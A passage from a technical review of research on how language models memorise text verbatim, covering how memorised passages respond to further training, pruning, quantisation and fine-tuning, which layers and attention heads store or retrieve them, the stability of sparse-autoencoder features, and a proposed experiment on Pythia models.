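Any frequently repeated passage whose loss has settled would show part of this pattern. Suppose a passage appears in one batch in 1,000, and each appearance lowers its loss by 0.5. If the loss stays level, the other 999 updates must together raise it by 0.5, or about 0.0005 each. A rare passage has no regular repetitions to lower its loss, so its loss can stay level only if other updates have almost no net effect on it. The negative alignment therefore shows how much of the model's recall depends on repetition, but not why these passages need it.

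The recollected passages are a selected group, because the final model still recites all or most of them. If later training had overwritten a passage with three copies, that passage would now be among the controls. The result therefore describes the rare passages that lasted and provides little evidence of how often rare passages last. Near-zero alignment cannot be the whole explanation, since the controls have it too.

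Chang and Khanna's argument about coherence implies that the independence protecting recollected passages during training on other text should also make them easier to unlearn. Such a passage could survive long training on other text because those updates happen to go in directions that don't affect it, yet still be easy to remove with updates that target it directly.

The high sensitivity of recited passages is harder to explain, since the loss should flatten as a model approaches certainty. Stoehr and colleagues found that memorised paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M had smaller gradients overall than other paragraphs. However, they took the gradient at the model's current weights, whereas Φ is an average over a step. If a passage sits at the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss, its slope is close to zero there but grows within a short distance, as in the example where it rose from 0.5 to 8.5.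 Recited passages would then look stable at the current weights and still react strongly to an update, though neither study tested this explanation.

### What happens when the repetition stops

The direct way to test whether a model forgets repeated passages is to stop showing them to it. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, did this with small transformers and 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. The most common sequence appeared twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones and trained for another 40,000 steps.

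The models learned the new set and forgot the old one, even though, at 256 sequences per step, the most common old sequence would have appeared roughly 850,000 times before the switch. The switch is harsher than anything in ordinary pretraining, because every old sequence disappeared at once and the new ones competed for the same weights. The result is still evidence against the idea that repetition makes a memory permanent.

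Training on the first set also made the models memorise the second faster, an effect Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorisation. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences after a single presentation. This could help explain how a language model recalls a text it has seen only once or twice, although the sequences had none of the structure of language. Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer presentations, whereas Eichin and colleagues report that larger Pythia models do not memorise faster. The two studies differ in both material and measure, since Eichin and colleagues followed passages they already knew the final model would recite.

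Larger Pythia models did better on forgetting. In the lower layers, other text affected recited passages less as model size increased, and in the largest models weight decay slightly helped memorised passages on average.

### Direction matters as well as size

A random direction in a space of a billion weights typically has an alignment of about 1/√1,000,000,000, or 0.00003, with any given gradient. An update with an alignment of −0.01 therefore raises the loss through its slope about 300 times as much as random noise of the same size. Noise also affects the loss through curvature, but most of it lies in directions that have little effect on any particular passage. So a heavily repeated passage might survive rounding the weights to four bits, as most of the *Harry Potter* text did in the fine-tuned model, and still fade during further training on other text.

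The reverse could hold for a recollected passage. Ordinary updates may leave it intact because they rarely move the weights it depends on, but rounding moves nearly all weights, including those. The passages that best survive rounding therefore may not be the ones that best survive further training. One could test this by applying rounding and further training separately to the same model, with weight changes of equal size, and comparing the rise in loss on the same passages.

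### Predicting memorisation early in training

In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited passages had diverged from the loss on control passages by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages had done so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000 the model correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, nearly twice the share for the controls. Its score on BLiMP, a test of basic grammar, levelled off at about the same time, so memorisation developed alongside general language ability.

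Eichin and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell the 64 passages that the final model would recite from the 64 controls. At step 10,000, the classifier was right 84.4% of the time using the loss alone, 75.0% using sensitivity, update size and alignments, and 90.6% using all of these. The gain over the loss alone was eight passages out of 128. Accuracy peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the gain at step 10,000 was larger, from 77.3% to 88.3%.

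These accuracies come from balanced groups. If a model memorised 1% of its training passages and the classifier was right 90.6% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised passages, only about one in eleven of the passages it flagged would be memorised. *Position* therefore lists predicting individual memorised passages as an open problem. It also cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. At that earlier stage, a model may not yet have learned enough about language to encode a passage.

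### Removing the weights that learned the passages

To find the weights responsible, Eichin and colleagues estimated how much each weight had helped reduce the loss on the 64 memorised passages during training. They then set the highest-ranked weights in the final model to zero. With a ranking based on the first 2,000 steps, zeroing one weight in 5,000 left Pythia-1B able to recite almost none of the passages. With rankings from later in training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough, and this raised the loss on the control passages by less than 0.1 nats per token.

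This is far more precise than the curvature edit of OLMo-2, which raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 nats per token. However, the researchers tested recitation on the same passages they had used to rank the weights, whereas the OLMo-2 edit also suppressed quotations from a different source. The experiment shows that these 64 passages depend on a few weights, but other memorised passages may depend on different ones.

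A high ranking did not always indicate storage. When the researchers included the token embeddings, they dominated the ranking, but zeroing them damaged ordinary prediction as much as recitation. Training had changed the embeddings a lot without making them specific to memorised text.

Most of the weights that the researchers zeroed were in attention layers, which is puzzling because memorised passages aligned with their own updates most strongly in the MLP layers. In Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, zeroing a single attention head stopped most recitation. With one head in the first layer removed, only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage remained extractable. The loss on control passages rose by about 0.25 nats per token, so the head also matters for other text. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, no single head that they tested had this effect.

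Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with random sequences suggest an explanation. After a one-layer model had forgotten its first set of sequences, they restored its old MLP weights and kept the new attention weights. The hybrid model predicted the old sequences better than chance without further training. A simple classifier could identify which sequence a model was processing with over 80% accuracy when given its attention outputs, but with well under 50% when given its MLP outputs. It seems that attention represents the sequence in a way that works for both old and new sets, and the MLP layers store what comes next. If language models work the same way, removing an attention head could stop recitation by cutting off access to passages that remain in the MLP layers.

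### Early layers or late layers?

In the Pythia models, learning and forgetting were both strongest in the lower layers. Memorised passages were most sensitive there, and other text worked against recited passages mainly in the first four layers. Stoehr and colleagues also found that memorised paragraphs had relatively large gradients in lower layers. They identified one attention head in GPT-Neo's layer 1 that stood out and attended mostly to the rarest words in the prompt. They suggest that the model may look up a passage by its rare words.

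Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reach the opposite conclusion, that attention in the later layers is primarily responsible for memorisation. In six GPT-Neo and Pythia models, they switched off attention in one layer at a time by making each token attend only to itself. Doing this to a layer in the last quarter of the model reduced recitation considerably and barely affected performance on standard benchmarks.

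The two answers partly reflect different criteria. Suppose a model recites 100 test passages and scores 60% on a benchmark. Without attention in an early layer, it recites none and scores 30%. Without attention in a late layer, it recites 20 and scores 59%. Recitation depends more on the early layer, but removing attention in the late layer is the better trade-off because it prevents most recitation and barely lowers the score. Menta and colleagues looked for layers with this kind of trade-off. The search that chose layers 23 to 25 for the OLMo-2 edit used a similar criterion, so it could miss memorised text in layers that also support general ability.

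Changes made in earlier layers also pass through more layers, where they can grow. Menta and colleagues prove upper bounds which suggest that switching off attention earlier can disturb the output more. So even if memorised content is spread evenly across layers, a study that measures only lost recitation is likely to point to early layers, and one that also penalises general damage to late ones.

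Dentan and colleagues propose that the studies disagree because they used different kinds of passages. Their own classifiers relied on lower layers for guessed passages and on the last layers for recalled ones, and they found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' samples were code, which is often guessable. This may explain some of the disagreement, but Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text and still found the strongest effects in lower layers. Eichin and colleagues' method measures where training stores a passage, whereas attention patterns show how the model retrieves it, so both findings could hold for the same passage.

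### Differences between model families

Differences between the models may also explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, and measured how far the model's output departed from the memorised text. In the two models they compared in detail, the heads that mattered for many kinds of text were mostly in the early and middle layers. Beyond those layers, their number fell steadily in Pythia-12B, but OLMo2-13B had more of them in later layers too.

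Across all 20 models, the pattern of layer importance was more similar within a family than between families. Pythia models of different sizes had an average similarity close to 0.9, while StarCoder, which was trained only on code, was the least like the others. Results from Pythia or GPT-Neo, which most of the studies above used, may therefore not apply to other model families.

The important heads also vary with the text. Chen and colleagues listed the most important fifth of the heads for each passage or kind of text. In Pythia-12B, the lists for two passages of the same kind shared 68% of their heads on average. The lists for two different kinds of text shared 15%, barely above the 11% expected by chance. A study that samples mostly code will therefore find different heads from one that samples prose.

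Chen and colleagues also read out the most likely next token at each layer. For both memorised and other text, the probability of the output token rose slowly at first, then sharply in the later layers. They suggest that early layers retrieve a memorised passage and later layers turn it into output, in which case intervening in either the early or the later layers could stop recitation.

### The case that memorisation is distributed

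If many parts of a network contribute to each memory, no single layer holds it. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) tested this by fine-tuning small language models on 12 classification tasks, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. They then replaced some of a model's layers with those of a twin model trained on the correct labels.

Replacing any one layer usually removed less than 15% of the memorised wrong labels. In the two tasks described in most detail, removing all of them required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers tended to matter more, though later layers played a larger part in tasks where the model generalised well. The hidden states moved gradually from the true class towards the wrong one. Replacing early layers worked better because it stopped this movement before it had gone far, so this doesn't mean that those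 layers held most of the memory.

Dankers and Titov also checked whether the methods could find a memory whose location was known. They forced a model to learn wrong labels in two chosen layers, then used each method to try to identify those layers. Swapping or retraining layers worked almost perfectly, though the experiment favours these methods because it confines learning to whole layers. Gradients and probes ranked a correct layer first just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. For Pythia, gradients did barely better than guessing. These results are a reason for caution about Stoehr and colleagues' gradient maps and, to a lesser extent, the Pythia study, which uses a more elaborate gradient method and supports its results by removing weights.

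Language models that recite text also show signs of distributed memorisation. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, two benchmarks led to different sets of removable heads, and removing either set suppressed a large share of the memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues found influences throughout the network, although these peaked in the lower layers. They cite Dankers's *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing* (2026) for the view that verbatim memorisation is distributed across the model.

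If every passage depends on one early attention head for retrieval, removing that head stops recitation even if the passages are stored across many parts of the model. The single-head result in small Pythia models is therefore compatible with distributed storage. The result does not hold in larger models, possibly because they have several heads that can retrieve passages.

Restoring old weights would give better evidence of where a memory sits than removing current ones. Damage to any part needed for recitation can stop the model reciting a passage, but only restoring a part that holds something specific to that passage should bring it back. With Pythia's public checkpoints, one could find passages that the model recited midway through training and later lost, then restore the older weights one layer at a time, separately for attention and MLP layers. Weights from different checkpoints may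 not work well together, so the experiment would also need passages the model never memorised as a control.

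## Whether individual features survive changes to the weights

A change to the weights could make the features a model uses to recite a passage less distinct long before the model stops reciting it. It could also leave those features intact while later layers stop using them. Tests of recitation and accuracy measure only the output, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish these cases. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers examine the features themselves, although an SAE is also a trained network and introduces its own errors.

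### What counts as the same feature

Suppose a model has a feature for legal prose that fires on the MIT licence. After a change to the weights, the feature may keep its direction, which researchers measure by the cosine similarity between its old and new directions. It may keep its firing pattern, activating on the same tokens about as strongly as before. It may also keep its effect on the output, so that removing it changes the model's predictions as much as before.

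A feature can keep one of these properties and lose another. If its direction turns by 60 degrees and later layers adjust to match, its effect stays the same. If only the later layers change, its direction and firing pattern stay the same, but its effect may change.

Studies of feature stability also differ in what they compare. Some compare one model before and after a change to its weights, and only these measure the effect of a parameter perturbation. Others train several SAEs on one unchanged model, each from a different random seed, and count how many features recur. Any differences they find come from the SAEs. A few compare two separately trained models, which differ in all their weights at once, so the comparison does not measure the effect of small changes.

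### Rounding the weights and keeping the SAE fixed

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) has the cleanest before-and-after comparison. Duan applied a frozen SAE, trained on the original model, to the hidden states of both the original and the rounded model on the same tokens. A feature's stability is the correlation between its activations in the two models. Duan counts a feature as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5.

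| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: survived | Damaged | Change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

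At six bits, most of the features that did not survive were blurred rather than lost. The shares depend on the cutoff. For Pythia at six bits, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8, and 44% with 0.95.

Duan concludes that perplexity can miss damage to features, because at seven bits Gemma's perplexity improved while 19% of its features degraded. In Pythia-70M, perplexity and features got worse together. Gemma's perplexity figures may be unreliable, however. The intact model had a perplexity of 459, or 46 when Duan gave it more context, while Pythia-70M, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, scored about 68. The two models split text into different tokens, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that something in the set-up kept Gemma from working normally.

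The best single predictor of survival was a feature's peak activation. At six bits, 13% of the Pythia features in the lowest quarter survived, compared with 96% of those in the highest. In Gemma the shares were 5% and 92%. One would expect this if rounding added similar noise to every feature. For a feature whose activations have a standard deviation of s, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the correlation with the original activations to s/√(s² + 1). This is 0.89 for s = 2 and 0.97 for s = 4, so the same noise puts only the weaker feature below the cutoff. Pruning about a sixth of the weights had a similar effect on perplexity to rounding and harmed mostly the same features.

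These figures leave out features that fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which is about 200 tokens in the Pythia sample of 200,000. A feature that fired only on one 64-token passage would not have been counted.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantised small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. It proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that rounding leaves single features usable but makes combinations of many blurred features unreliable. Recitation might fail in the same way, since it needs the right combination of features at every token.

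### Pruning and rare features

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared the directions of features instead of their firing patterns. They removed between 20% and 60% of the weights from Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and trained new SAEs on each pruned model. One pruning method removed the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, also took into account how large the inputs to each weight usually are. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

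In Gemma 3, 73% of features survived when the researchers removed the smallest 20% of the weights, and 1% survived when they removed 60%. With Wanda the shares were 84% and 17%. Survival depended strongly on how often a feature fired:

| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth of features | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | smallest 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
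| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | smallest 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | smallest 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share their weights with many other features, while a rare feature relies on a few weights that pruning is unlikely to remove together. If so, a feature that fires only on one memorised passage should be durable, contrary to the view that memorisation is fragile.

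However, the comparison has a serious weakness. When the researchers trained SAEs from different seeds on the same model, only 1–4% of the features matched. Between intact and lightly pruned models, 50–80% matched, which they take as evidence that they are measuring a real effect of pruning. But for that comparison they always used SAEs with seed 0. If the seed also set the SAEs' starting values, both SAEs began with identical features, and any feature that moved little during training would match regardless of the pruning. Rare features probably move least, because a feature in this type of SAE learns mainly when it fires. The shared start could therefore explain both the high survival and the advantage of rare features. A simple control would be to train an SAE with seed 0 on a network with random weights and count how many features still match.

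Duan's results avoid this problem because the SAE never changed, and they support the same conclusion. Features that fired more often survived rounding less often, and rarer features survived better once Duan controlled for how strongly they fired. This is some independent evidence that rare features are at least as durable as common ones, down to the cutoff of 0.1% of tokens.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the output. They removed features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features had almost identical effects, within 1.2% of each other. But the effects were implausibly large, at 0.27 to 0.91 nats for one feature out of thousands. To remove a feature, they replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction of it, and in the intact Gemma 3 that reconstruction missed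 37% of the variance. Most of the measured effect probably comes from this error, which is the same whichever feature is removed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether surviving features matter more.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that features still work either. An SAE that Google trained on the intact Gemma 3 missed 1.1% of the variance in that model's hidden states, and only 2.4% after Wanda pruning removed half the weights, even though the pruning raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, likewise found that SAEs trained on the intact GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B described half-pruned versions nearly as well as SAEs trained on the pruned models. These scores average over all features, so they could stay good even if individual features failed.

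### Fine-tuning

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Like Duan, Chopra used a frozen SAE, and compared the raw hidden states and the SAE's feature activations before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the cosine similarities after 2,000 training examples for three of the tasks.

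| Task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the features change a lot even though the hidden states look stable. A high cosine similarity between hidden states is weak evidence that the features are stable, because hidden states often share a large component unrelated to the particular token. If a state changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.99, although the part that distinguishes this token from others has turned by 90 degrees.

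The low similarity between features is also hard to interpret. SAE features switch on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the hidden state can turn one feature off and another on. Chopra did not compare fine-tuning with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning disturbs features more than random changes would.

Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, affected three times as many features at layer 7 as at layer 22 (30 versus 10). But the analysis took the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

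### How features fade during further training

Correlations and cosines show that a feature has changed, but not how. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account for networks that learn one task after another. Further training can rotate a feature's vector or change its length, and either change can make the feature harder to distinguish from others. Masip and colleagues measure how distinguishable a feature is by its allocated capacity, which has the same formula as Henighan and colleagues' measure of how much of a dimension each training example has to itself. Suppose a layer has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). They don't overlap, so each has a capacity of 1. If the second rotates to (0.6, 0.8), both capacities fall to 0.74. If the first then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41 and the second's rises to 0.92.

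A feature that keeps its capacity can still fail to reach the output if later layers read it along its old direction. In the example, a layer that still reads along (0, 1) picks up only 0.8 of the second feature. Further training can correct this mismatch, but later layers cannot recover capacity that an earlier layer has lost.

To find out which features change, Masip and colleagues analysed a simple model in which one vector w reads the features and predicts an output. When it trains on a new task, the average update to a feature is

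Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼsᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here φᵢ is the vector of feature i, η is the learning rate, γⱼ is how strongly w reads feature j, sᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations of features i and j, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's activation and the correct output. If feature i is never active during the new task, sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are both zero and φᵢ does not change. The features most at risk of changing are those that are active in both tasks but are associated with different answers in each.

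This may explain what Eichin and colleagues saw in Pythia. A recollected passage would survive training on other text if its features rarely fired on that text. The features of a licence would fire on many other documents, so they would keep changing. The simple model also predicts that weight decay slowly shrinks unused features. Nobody has tested either prediction on memorised passages.

Masip and colleagues tested their account on a vision transformer that learned five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn. They used a crosscoder, a variant of an SAE that learns one set of features for several versions of a network and gives each feature a separate vector in each version. As the network learned new pairs, its accuracy on old ones dropped and the vectors of their most important features shrank, while overlap hardly changed. The researchers then built a new readout that used the features' current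 directions. This restored accuracy on the first pair but barely helped with the others, so the main cause of the forgetting was probably that features faded, rather than that they rotated. They describe the results as preliminary because they come from one small network and five features per task.

### How much SAEs vary by chance

All these results depend on the SAE, so it matters whether a second SAE would find the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting values. It scored each feature by the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, the unstable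 share levelled off at about 8%.

Removing unstable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. A feature tied to the exact wording of one passage would be similarly rare and specific, so a second SAE may well not find it.

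The unstable features from one SAE nevertheless spanned nearly the same space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in random directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but any given feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can describe a crowded plane equally well with many sets of directions, so the plane is reproducible even though the individual features are not. For rare features, it may therefore be better to ask whether the space they span survives a weight change.

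The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as the reference. Limited data probably explains why so few features matched across seeds in Borobia and colleagues' study, which drew its training data from only 1.5 million tokens.

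The examples that Ghosh and colleagues print also support the concern about shared starting values. In two of the three matched pairs, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same values.

Lan and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that even separately trained language models have similar feature spaces. The spaces agree better than the individual features do, as with SAEs trained from different seeds.

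SAEs can also memorise their own training data. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimates that 35–45% of the features in a widely used SAE for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. A feature that fires on the MIT licence may therefore be detecting the phrase "hereby granted", and would fire on those words in any contract. Dooms and Wilhelm reduced the problem by giving the SAE a separate lookup table with one vector per token, so that its features could represent context instead.

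### The loss kernel

One can also study how single passages react to weight changes without identifying any features. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample many sets of weights near the trained ones, record the loss on every example for each sample, and calculate which losses rise and fall together. They draw the weights w from a distribution known as a local posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

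where w* is the trained weights and L the total training loss. The first term makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and the second keeps w close to w*. β and γ set the strength of the two terms. In practice, the researchers start from the trained model and take many small training steps with random noise added. The loss kernel is the table of covariances

K(z, z′) = Cov[loss on z, loss on z′]

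over the sampled weights. Its diagonal holds the variance of each example's loss, which measures how unstable that example is.

Suppose four samples give these losses on two software licences and a rare encyclopaedia entry:

| Sample | Licence A | Licence B | Encyclopaedia entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The variances are 0.01 and 0.04 for the two licences and 0.25 for the encyclopaedia entry, so the entry is the least stable. The covariance between the licences is 0.02, the highest possible with these variances, because their losses always move together. The covariance of either licence with the entry is zero. This suggests that the licences depend on the same weights and the entry on different ones.

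Adam and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer that had learned to add and divide modulo 97. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger, as expected if the network used a separate mechanism for each. They also applied the method to the image classifier Inception-v1, using 10,000 photographs. Images whose losses moved together tended to show related things, such as different breeds of dog, and the overall pattern resembled an established hierarchy of word meanings. During training, the split between animals and objects appeared before finer groups.

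They did not test memorised text, but the method suits the question because it favours changes that keep the total loss low. If the total loss is bowl-shaped around w*, the sampled weights have a variance of 1/(βλ + γ) along a direction with curvature λ. With β = γ = 1, that is about 0.01 along a direction with a curvature of 100, and 0.5 along one with a curvature of 1. Suppose the loss on one passage slopes along the first direction, and the loss on another slopes equally steeply along the second. The second passage's loss then has about 50 times the variance. If the curvature account is right that memorised text relies on flat directions, its variances on the diagonal should be unusually large. A test would also need to record the average rise in loss, since a passage that got worse by the same amount in every sample would have a variance of zero.

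### Susceptibilities

A related method measures how much a particular part of the network matters to a given token. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, vary the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and define its susceptibility for a token as

χ = −Cov[rise in overall loss, loss on the token − overall loss]

After the researchers subtract each component's average, a negative value means that changes to the component that harm the model overall also tend to make the token less probable, so the component normally supports that prediction. A positive value means that the component normally works against the prediction. The name comes from physics, because χ also measures how the component responds to a slight change in the mix of training data, such as more computer code.

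In a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, the susceptibilities separated attention heads with different functions, including those that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. Applied to memorised passages, the method could show which heads support a recited passage under small weight changes, without the general damage caused by switching off a whole head.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have done

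No published study appears to have tracked the features of known memorised passages through small changes to the weights. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* compared memorised passages with an equal number of non-memorised ones before and after pruning, but measured only the models' output. Duan did measure features, before and after rounding the weights, but used ordinary text and left out the rarest features.

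A combined study could use Pythia, which has public lists of memorised passages and existing SAEs for several of its models. Pythia-160M would be a reasonable choice, since the smallest Pythia model has few recollected passages. The test set would contain recited and recollected passages, along with ordinary passages that the model predicts with equal confidence. It would also need passages that share short phrases with the memorised ones, to rule out features that only detect a common pair of tokens.

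The experimenter would first use a frozen SAE to find features that fire much more on a memorised passage than on its controls. A 64-token passage gives few measurements, so it would help to place several different openings in front of it, as Rupa and Andy did for their probe. The experimenter would then add Gaussian noise to the weights, starting at a level that hardly changes the loss on ordinary text and increasing it gradually, with many random draws at each level. The same test could then be repeated with rounded weights and with further training, using weight changes of the same size as the noise.

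At each level, the experimenter would feed the model the true passage, so that both versions process the same tokens, and record four things:

- the correlation between each feature's activations before and after the change
- how much of the hidden state lies in the space that the passage's features span
- the effect of removing each feature, beyond the error that the SAE's reconstruction causes by itself
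- the loss per token on the passage.

Features with a low peak activation fail first whatever they represent, so each passage feature would need a comparison feature with a similar peak and firing rate. Repeating the analysis with several SAEs trained from different seeds would show which results depend on the choice of SAE.

If the passage features became less distinct sooner than their comparison features, and the loss on the passage rose at the same time, the representation of memorised content would itself be fragile. If the features survived while the loss rose, the weight changes would have damaged how later layers use them, and a small amount of retraining might restore the model's ability to reproduce the passage. If the features became less distinct but the loss stayed low, either the model would not depend on them to produce the passage or it would have other ways to produce the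 same words.
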